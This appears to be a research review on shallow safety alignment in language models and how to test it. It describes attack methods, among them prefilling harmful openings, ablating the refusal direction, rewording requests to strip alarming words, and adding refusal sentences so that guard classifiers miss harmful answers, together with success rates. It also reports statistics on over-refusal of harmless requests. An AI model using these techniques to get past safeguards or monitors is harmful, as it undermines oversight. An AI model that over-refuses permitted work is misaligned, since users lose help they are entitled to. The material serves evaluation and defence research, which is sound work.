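# Shallow safety alignment in language models, and whether more diverse refusal data fixes it

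## How models are trained to refuse, and three ways a refusal can be shallow

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller, chosen dataset, here one that pairs harmful requests with refusals. The resulting model usually refuses the obvious cases. But the refusal can rest on a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the right answer on the training data without being the reason it is right. The shortcut can be the first few words of the answer or an alarming word in the request. When that feature changes, the refusal fails. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and a common remedy is more diverse refusal data. However, "diverse" can mean several different things, which don't all have the same effect.

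### How a text predictor comes to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token in an answer therefore depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model has just produced. An answer that begins "I cannot" tends to continue very differently from one that begins "Sure, here is".

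Pretraining comes first and produces the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that the Allen Institute for AI published together with its training data. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages of the same kind, before the stages that turned them into assistants. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large base model completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

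Base models sometimes refuse requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested one on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. With no special cue, the base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones, with a harmful-response rate of 27.3%. Refusal training can therefore build on behaviour that is already partly there, which helps explain why a little training has a large effect.

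The first push is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example is a prompt x and a written answer y, and training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to token t of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. In words, training makes every token of the written answer more probable. Take a harmful request that Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use as an illustration: how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. A refusal example pairs it with something like "I can't help with that". Such examples make up a small share of the whole. According to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million SFT examples, and its two datasets WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, which cover safety and other grounds for declining, contribute about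 61,000 of them.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. In the filing cabinet example, the better answer is the refusal and the worse one is burglary instructions. If the user is locked out of their own cabinet, instructions for opening it are the better answer and a refusal is the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses them to train a reward model that scores answers. The candidate answers often come from the model itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus one refusal forced by a system instruction.

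In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling eight answers to each harmful prompt and dropping every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. The method compares each answer's score with the average of its group, so if all eight answers to the filing-cabinet request are equally good refusals, the model learns nothing from them. If the model refuses every time, this kind of training can't correct it for refusing for poor reasons.

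The model that comes out of these stages is the aligned model.

### Terms for measuring a refusal

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests, usually altered to get past refusals, that the model answers harmfully. The measured rate depends on how answers are judged. Xue and colleagues look for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, use a classifier model to judge the answer. Phrase matching is poorly suited to testing models trained on varied refusals, because it can count a refusal in unfamiliar words as a successful attack.

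Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. Any evaluation has to report it alongside attack success rate (ASR), because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma-2-9B with ORPO, a form of preference training. ASR on the StrongREJECT test fell from 72.1% to 0.0%, but over-refusal on the safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 31.6%.

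A request is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a training dataset if the dataset contains no requests of that kind. For example, a request in Welsh is OOD for refusal data written entirely in English, even if the base model was trained on plenty of Welsh text.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, here over the next token:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

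The sum runs over every possible token v. Suppose that at the start of an answer the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives "I" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the two models give identical probabilities at the thirtieth token, the divergence there is zero. Plotting the divergence at each token shows where in an answer the training changed the model's predictions.

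### Shallow in the answer, in the prompt, or inside the model

People use "shallow" for at least three things. The original sense is about the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They found this pattern in the Llama and Gemma chat models they measured. Such a model refuses as long as its answer opens with a refusal, but little stops it from continuing harmfully if the answer opens some other way. A deeply aligned model, in their terms, can recover from a harmful start.

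A refusal can also be shallow in its response to the prompt, when surface cues trigger it and the intent of the request has little effect. Xue and colleagues define refusal triggers as harmless cues in harmful training prompts that the model comes to associate with refusing. In their example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video, only the fakery is harmful, but training also ties "create a video" and "Can you help me" to the refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that reason before answering, adds a second kind of cue. Besides words like "exploit", the models relied on the chat template, the fixed wrapper of role markers around every message. Stripping the template lowered safety scores even though the request stayed the same. A model that relies on such cues can therefore refuse a harmless request that contains them and answer a harmful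 one that lacks them.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) deliberately created such a shortcut. It used 256 harmful queries to make five versions of the training set. In each version, only the answers to queries containing one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") included an explicit refusal statement. Each resulting model complied less often with harmless prompts that contained the word chosen for its training set, and behaved much as before on other harmless prompts.

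In the remaining sense, a refusal is shallow if it depends on a few of the model's components or on one direction in its activations, the long vectors of numbers that represent each token as the model processes a prompt. The refusal direction r is the average activation over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones, scaled to length one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports the effect of removing this direction by replacing each activation vector h with h − (h·r)r. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to give unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless instructions. Nguyen and colleagues review other studies that traced refusal in Llama models to 50 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) or found that 5% of neurons had over 90% of the causal effect on safety.

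Newer work complicates the single-direction account of refusal but doesn't quite overturn it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and got clearly different vectors, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Recognising harm also differs from acting on it. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model's activations still marked a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding localized refusal components in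 some models does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

A model can be shallow in one of these senses and not in another, although *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists the first tokens, the few neurons and the single direction together as reasons why alignment is fragile. The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), in which Xie, Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some on recovery examples, in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They trained others with the refusal direction randomly deleted, so that the model had to refuse without it. They measured ASR under two conditions, one with the answer already begun harmfully and one with the refusal direction removed.

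| Further training | ASR, answer already begun harmfully | ASR, refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random deletion, no recovery examples | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Random deletion and recovery examples | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Recovery examples fixed the model's response to a harmful start but barely reduced its vulnerability to having the refusal direction removed. Random deletion protected against removal of the direction but did little against a harmful start. The recovery result also holds for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, where ASR fell to 0.2% after a harmful start but stayed near 80% with the direction removed. The random deletion result comes from only one model. Removing a direction also requires access to the model's internals, so for a model behind an ordinary chat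 interface, the right-hand column is better read as a test of the mechanism than as a practical risk.

Training a model to refuse later in its answer doesn't necessarily teach it to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Xue and colleagues trained Llama-2 on refusals placed after a brief affirmative opening, a method meant to make refusal extend deeper into the answer. They then edited the harm out of the harmful training prompts, so that a prompt about burglary became a question about accessing a filing cabinet legally and securely. The model refused 22.18% of these harmless prompts before training and 66.94% afterwards, even though the training loss weighted harmless examples at 0.8 and harmful ones at 0.2. This doesn't show that the later refusals caused the over-refusal, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

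### Two ideas from 2023

Researchers suspected that alignment was superficial before the term "shallow safety alignment" was in use. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 prompts and answers and got a capable assistant. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people, and they called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If so, a small dataset would be enough for alignment. Only 13 of their training prompts were at all toxic or malicious. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

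The hypothesis has not held up well as a general claim in its original wording. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on reasoning tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defended a more precise version, based on how short a program can be and still reach a given score using a pretrained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, though they tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, not refusals. The original idea may fit safety best. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that giving base models only the superficial part of what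 alignment adds was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but left a gap on mathematics and truthfulness.

The other idea, mismatched generalization, comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that the refusal examples don't cover. It may understand a harmful request that uses an unusual encoding, another language or an odd output format, but fail to refuse it because such requests fall outside the distribution of the refusal data. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not close this gap and may widen it, unless safety training also covers the new abilities.

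If the trouble is mismatched generalization, the natural fix is to broaden the data until it covers what the model can do. The superficial alignment hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. If a handful of examples can teach a model a refusing style, thousands more of the same kind may only reinforce that style. Zhou and colleagues found that training on 2,000 examples with varied prompts, from Stack Exchange, produced more helpful responses than training on 2,000 with uniform prompts, from wikiHow. But they didn't measure refusals, and the two sources differ in more than diversity.

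### What a dataset builder can vary

For refusal data, diversity comes down to five choices:

- The harmful requests: their topics, phrasing, languages and formats. Phishing and arson could join the filing cabinet.
- The harmless requests that go in alongside them. These can be general chat, or contrastive benign examples, which keep the wording or topic of a harmful request and pair it with a helpful answer, such as advice on opening one's own cabinet after losing the key.
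- The point at which the refusal starts, either at the first token or partway through an answer, as in a recovery example.
- The wording of the refusal, including its length and whether it always opens with the same apology.
- The reasons given. An answer can simply decline, or it can explain what makes the request harmful, and some datasets put that reasoning before the decision.

A refusal dataset can be diverse by the usual measure and still leave the shortcuts in place. It could cover a thousand kinds of crime, but if every prompt is full of alarming words and every response begins with "I'm sorry", both cues would predict the right answer as well as they do in a less diverse dataset.

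## Testing whether a model's refusals are shallow

A refusal benchmark can't show that a model relies on a superficial cue if every prompt contains that cue. Suppose the test requests are full of alarming words, as the training requests were, and the model always begins its own answers. A model that refuses based on those words alone, using a memorised opening, will score as well as one that recognises harm. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change either the cue or the harm while keeping the other fixed.

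It makes sense to start with tests that manipulate the answer, because they require only control over how it begins. Tests that rework the prompt come next, since people have to write and check the new prompts. Tests of the model's internals require access to its weights and are the hardest to interpret. All three kinds of test need a way to score answers, and the usual scoring methods also rely on shortcuts.

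### Starting the answer for the model

A tester can write the first few tokens of an answer and let the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. Qi and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2025) prefilled the openings of both refusals and harmful answers. They tested Llama-2 and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful.

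When no opening was supplied, the aligned models refused in nearly fixed words. Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then supplied openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training. The table shows the share of requests that the base models then answered harmfully.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
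|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no supplied opening, the aligned models gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama-2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. The five words "I apologize, but I cannot" were therefore enough to make the Llama-2 base model almost as safe as the aligned one. This is probably because people who write those words seldom go on to comply, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. So training could make a model look safe on this benchmark by changing only the first few words of its responses.

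To find out whether training actually does this, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' predictions throughout a harmful answer. Aligned models rarely write such answers, so they generated one for each of the 330 requests with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave both models the same request x and the same answer y, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each position k. *SAVeR²* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason about safety, writes out the average that such a plot shows:

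KL(k) = (1/|Dₖ|) Σ D( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

The sum runs over Dₖ, the examples that have a token at position k. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Late in a harmful answer, the aligned model's next-token predictions were similar to the base model's.

The last test measured behaviour. When the aligned models had to continue a harmful answer from its first k tokens, their attack success rate (ASR) rose quickly with k, from near zero to over 50%.

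These 2024 results come from small models that are no longer current, but newer measurements mostly agree with them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, and gave other models the first part of each one. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens.

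The result can depend on the longest opening a tester tries. After a 500-token opening, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0.0% and 1.3% of requests on four benchmarks, while a version trained on recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. A test that stopped at ten tokens would make the problem look much closer to solved in the trained version. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that refused later, or switched to safe advice without saying so, counted as failing. The figures probably understate recovery somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain a fall from 100% to 10%.

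*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used shorter openings of 5 to 25 tokens and measured an average attack success rate of 49.6% across five models, which fell to 21.7% after the paper's own safety training. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. When an attack counted as successful if any one of a set of prepared openings worked, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all the open-weight models in that study and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, one of the most resistant.

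The same study found that scoring only the final answer can miss successful attacks on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In several model families, a successful attack produced harmful text almost entirely within the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal.

Prefilling has limits as a test, partly because a model may notice that it didn't write the opening. In a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted, detected 9–35% of openings that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual behaviour without reporting anything. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether they flagged the opening, while a mismatch in preferences mainly affected whether they reverted. A model may therefore recover better from an opening that another model wrote than from a harmful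 answer it has slipped into by itself, so it helps to include some openings in its own style. Some models also don't accept prefilled answers from outside users, so only their developers can run this test. These include Claude 4.6 and later, according to a software release note, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

### Reading a divergence plot

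If a model's base version is public, anyone can plot the divergence between the two at each token position with little compute, but the plots are easy to misread.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) used a related measure. At each position, it counted the tokens that the base model Llama-3.1-8B gave a higher probability than the aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. The counts followed the same shallow pattern as KL divergence and were higher in harmful contexts than in harmless ones. But the two models come from different releases, so safety training can't account for all of the difference between them.

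This pattern does not always appear. *SAVeR²* reports that after its reasoning-based training, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts. Divergence stayed very low on general prompts, so the training is unlikely to have simply changed the model's style everywhere.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference model matters when measuring divergence. Its model writes an assessment before deciding. The aligned model diverged from an unaligned version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the divergence then faded. Both versions diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and stayed apart from it, because the base model starts answering immediately. Someone who compared the aligned model only with the base model could mistake this difference in format for deep safety alignment. A model that uses the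 same format without the safety training is the more informative reference.

If "sorry" nearly always comes early, high divergence at early positions may be due to the word rather than the position. To isolate the word's effect, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a token's average divergence and subtracts the average divergence at the positions where the token appears. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ignores position and ranks tokens by how much the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differs from that of its base model on harmful questions, keeping the top 50. A dataset builder could use such a list to see which words the refusals depend on.

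Even a well-made plot measures only how far training moved the model's predictions. Divergence can be high at the hundredth token when the model has only changed the style of its harmful answer, so testing with prefilled answers is still necessary.

### Changing the prompt

A model can pass all the tests described so far and still base its refusals on keywords. Liu and colleagues describe a prompt as a pair X = (C, S), where C is what the person wants and S is the set of surface cues that correlate with harmful requests in the training data. This suggests two procedures, one that changes C and keeps S, and one that changes S and keeps C.

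The tester rewrites a harmful request to make it harmless, keeping as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request to break into an office filing cabinet becomes a question from someone who has lost the key to their own cabinet. The harmless version should keep the verbs and nouns most likely to act as cues, along with the sentence's length and form. Otherwise the model can tell the two requests apart by something other than intent. Xue and colleagues did much the same when they edited the harm out of their training prompts.

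The score should apply to the pair, which counts as correct only if the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and answers 60 of their 100 harmless twins. Those rates are consistent with anywhere from 50 to 60 correct pairs. A model that relies entirely on the words the two prompts share will treat both prompts alike and get no pairs right, however high its refusal rate.

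A tester can reword a harmful request to remove its alarming vocabulary but keep its intent. Labelbox, which sells training data, calls this "intent laundering" in *The AI safety illusion*. Part of the method replaces words that have negative connotations with neutral ones. For example, an AdvBench request to "manipulate" people becomes a request to "impact" them, while the rest of the sentence still makes the purpose clear. Putting the request in the past tense is another way to reword it. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) studies features that have even less to do with intent, such as an instruction to format the answer as a list. A tester can add or remove these without changing the request itself.

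A reworded prompt may no longer be harmful. "Impact" is vaguer than "manipulate", and if the rest of the sentence were vaguer too, a model would be right to answer. At least two people who haven't seen the original should therefore read each reworded prompt and say what it asks for. It also helps to check whether the answers contain what the original request was after, because a model that doesn't refuse but gives bland advice about persuasion hasn't failed.

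The two procedures catch opposite errors, and reliance on surface cues can cause both. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied defences for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Defences that had learned surface cues missed 73–86% of the attacks that avoided those cues and rejected 25–71% of harmless content. Finding both errors requires testing with unfamiliar attacks as well as harmless content.

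### Removing the refusal direction

A tester with access to a model's activations can look for the mechanism behind its refusals. The tester calculates the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and then removes it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to calculate a candidate direction at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. It used another 32 of each to choose a direction that stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. Removing each model's chosen direction largely disabled refusal in all 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

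The measured effect depends partly on the test conditions. On 159 HarmBench requests, removal gave Llama-2-7B an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the ASR was 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it. Results for two models are comparable only if both were tested with the same setting.

It is less clear whether failing the test means a model's refusals are poor. Nearly all ordinary chat models fail it, so it barely distinguishes better refusal datasets from worse ones. A model that assessed every request carefully might also represent its decision to refuse along a single direction. Removing that direction would stop the refusals, but it wouldn't show that the judgement behind them was shallow.

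The choice of test prompts also matters. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by whether they called for a refusal and whether the unmodified model refused them, then took 50 from each of the four groups. The unmodified model's refusal and over-refusal rates are therefore exactly 50%, so either can rise or fall. When they removed a direction computed from safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. If the test set had contained only dangerous requests, all refusal would have seemed to be gone.

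Whether a reasoning model refuses can also depend on its written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) therefore tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its original reasoning, with reasoning rewritten during the intervention, and with no reasoning. It found that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. A result from one of these conditions may not hold in the others.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

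A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tell these cases apart by reading the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers.

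Zhao and colleagues looked at requests that the model handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to accept had activations close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the end of the whole prompt, their activations were instead close to those of harmless requests it accepted. The activations therefore grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model would refuse at the second. They computed a direction from the activations at each position, and in Llama-2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only around 0.1.

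Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so distinguishing them requires a task in which they have different effects. One experiment followed each instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to produce refusing words without changing the model's assessment of the request.

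A commenter on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The post's reply largely agreed. It said that "refusal direction" is a functional name for something that makes the model produce words that express refusal, and called this a shallower form of refusal. On that reading, the single-direction test measures how easily one can switch refusal wording on and off, which is narrower than testing whether the model decides to decline.

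Distinguishing the refusal signal from the harmfulness signal helps diagnose why a refusal fails. Some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. More examples of what counts as harmful may not help much then, because the model already represents the harm but fails to act on it. If the harmfulness signal is missing, training on a broader range of requests is the more natural remedy. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the answer begins, so the harmfulness signal doesn't stay strong under every attack.

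Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the middle of answers. They inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and trained a linear classifier on the activations there. The classifier separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% validation accuracy across model families. With Gemma-2-9B, it flagged at least 99.7% of harmful answers after 500 tokens, when the model itself refused almost nothing. This doesn't prove that the model detected the harm and continued anyway, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. But it makes it unlikely that the model failed to refuse because that information was completely absent.

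A direction meant to measure harmfulness can instead reflect a superficial feature of the prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions used to estimate the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the final token explained how strongly prompts scored on the direction, so the direction may have been tracking punctuation. Matching the two prompt sets for endings, length and format can help avoid this problem, as can subtracting the average for each final token, which the study did in a follow-up check.

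### Scoring the answers

The simplest scorer searches responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It misses refusals that are worded differently. It also does not check for harm, so a response that apologizes and then gives the instructions still counts as a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* therefore reported two scores, one from phrase matching and one from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

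A scorer based on harm needs a clear rule for what counts as harmful. The judge in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) marked an answer as harmful only if it gave meaningful assistance towards a harmful goal, so refusals, safe redirections, and empty or irrelevant answers all counted as safe. This is a sensible definition of harm, but a broken model that writes nonsense would get a perfect score, so the tester also has to check answers to harmless requests.

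Many researchers use a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or answers as harmful, to judge a model's answers. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, show that guards can learn to treat refusing words as a sign of safety. WildGuardMix, a common training set for guards, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. Dataset builders often get their unharmful answers from aligned models and their harmful ones from unaligned models, so the data contains very few answers that refuse and then give harmful content. A guard can therefore label nearly every refusal in training correctly by looking only for refusing words.

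To test this, they inserted a refusal sentence at the start of harmful answers and left everything else unchanged. The detection failure rate is the number of answers that the guard first labelled harmful but relabelled unharmful after at least one of three refusal sentences was inserted, as a share of all harmful answers. As a control, they inserted neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France. The table gives the results on 282 harmful answers from the WildGuard test set.

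| Guard | Training data | Failures with refusal sentence | Failures with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard-7B caught 67.38% of the harmful answers before the change, so fewer than 30% were still caught regardless of which refusal sentence was used. If a model tends to apologise before complying, its ASR as measured with a guard like this could be less than a third of the true value. Fuller refusals had stronger effects. The failure rate was 4.63% with "I cannot" alone and the full 37.72% with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" alone.

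The guards trained on Aegis2 data did much better. That dataset adds 5,200 synthetic safe answers that offer alternatives, explain the possible harm or redirect the conversation, so the label "unharmful" no longer goes with one kind of wording. This suggests that more varied answers may weaken a shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard with and without the extra answers.

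A refusal sentence at the very end of an answer also has this effect. On a second test set, it led to failure rates of 59.39% for WildGuard-7B and 39.09% for the small version of Llama Guard 3. This complicates testing for models trained on recovery examples, because their answers may contain harmful text and then end in a refusal.

Feng and colleagues also offer a repair that doesn't retrain the guard. They collected 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed the guard's verdict, along with ordinary refusals and compliant answers that it should still judge correctly. They then learned which attention heads and neurons the wrong verdicts depended on, and switched those off permanently. In WildGuard-7B, they switched off 8.6% of the components, and the failure rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The average failure rate over seven guards fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. On the unaltered answers,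 average F1, which combines precision and recall, fell only slightly, from 75.26% to 74.96%. GuardReasoner-1B improved less and still failed on 11.70%. The repair also worked at other positions and on other datasets, but the main test used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so that test is weaker evidence about new wordings.

Guards that classify prompts have a matching problem with keywords. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word w goes with each label y in a guard's training data, using local mutual information:

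LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

In WildGuard's training data, the items most strongly associated with the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts in that data tend to be questions, and harmful ones commands. Meaningless strings of randomly chosen words associated with harm made guards flag more prompts as harmful, while adding words associated with safety to harmful prompts made them flag fewer. NemoGuard wrongly accepted up to 135 of 683 harmful prompts, and WildGuard up to 20.

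This helps explain why a guard can score very well on data like its own and much worse elsewhere. WildGuard's F1 was 88.7 on its own test set but 56.9 on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many safe prompts that look harmful. It caught 99.2% of the harmful prompts there, but about 60% of the prompts it flagged were safe. That share also depends on how many safe prompts the benchmark contains, so keywords don't account for all of the drop in F1.

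To reduce the guard's bias toward keywords, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords. They then ran the guard on the shuffled prompt and subtracted part of that score from the original. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safety lowered precision and raised recall. Weakening a shortcut also loses the cases it got right, and the method doesn't give the guard another way to judge them.

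The LMI formula is just as useful for checking a refusal dataset before training. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and one word appears in 10% of all prompts but only in harmful ones. Its LMI with the harmful label is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Listing the words with the highest scores shows which ones also need to appear in similar but harmless prompts.

Before using any scorer, a team should try it on harmful answers with a refusal sentence added at the start and at the end. During the main test, a person should read the answers on which two scorers disagree, along with a random sample of answers. The random sample is needed because two scorers can rely on the same shortcut and make the same mistake.

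### A worked design

To test whether a broader refusal dataset gives less shallow refusals than a narrower one, a team should fine-tune the same starting model on each, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. Otherwise the effect of having more examples could be mistaken for the effect of having more diverse ones.

The team then holds out whole families of request, such as all fraud, by removing them from both datasets before training. This tests whether refusal extends to a kind of harm absent from the training data. A random split of the prompts is not enough, because it puts one phishing request in training and a close paraphrase in the test. The same applies to formats, languages and methods of rewording. If B contains past-tense requests, a past-tense test measures coverage, and measuring generalisation requires a different rewording. *Locating and Steering Refusal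 Beyond Attention* took a step in this direction by fitting its defence on AdvBench and testing it on HarmBench, although different benchmarks can still contain the same families of request.

With three held-out families of 110 requests each, the test could look like this:

| Test set | Size | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests as written | 330 | ASR |
| The same requests, reworded | 330 | ASR, and its change from the row above |
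| The same requests, with the answer already begun harmfully | 330 at each of 5, 25, 100 and 500 tokens | ASR at each depth |
| Harmless twins of the harmful requests | 330 | Over-refusal, and share of pairs correct |

If B lowers ASR from 12% to 5% and raises over-refusal from 6% to 20%, it may have made the model more reluctant in general without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The share of correct pairs would help show whether this happened.

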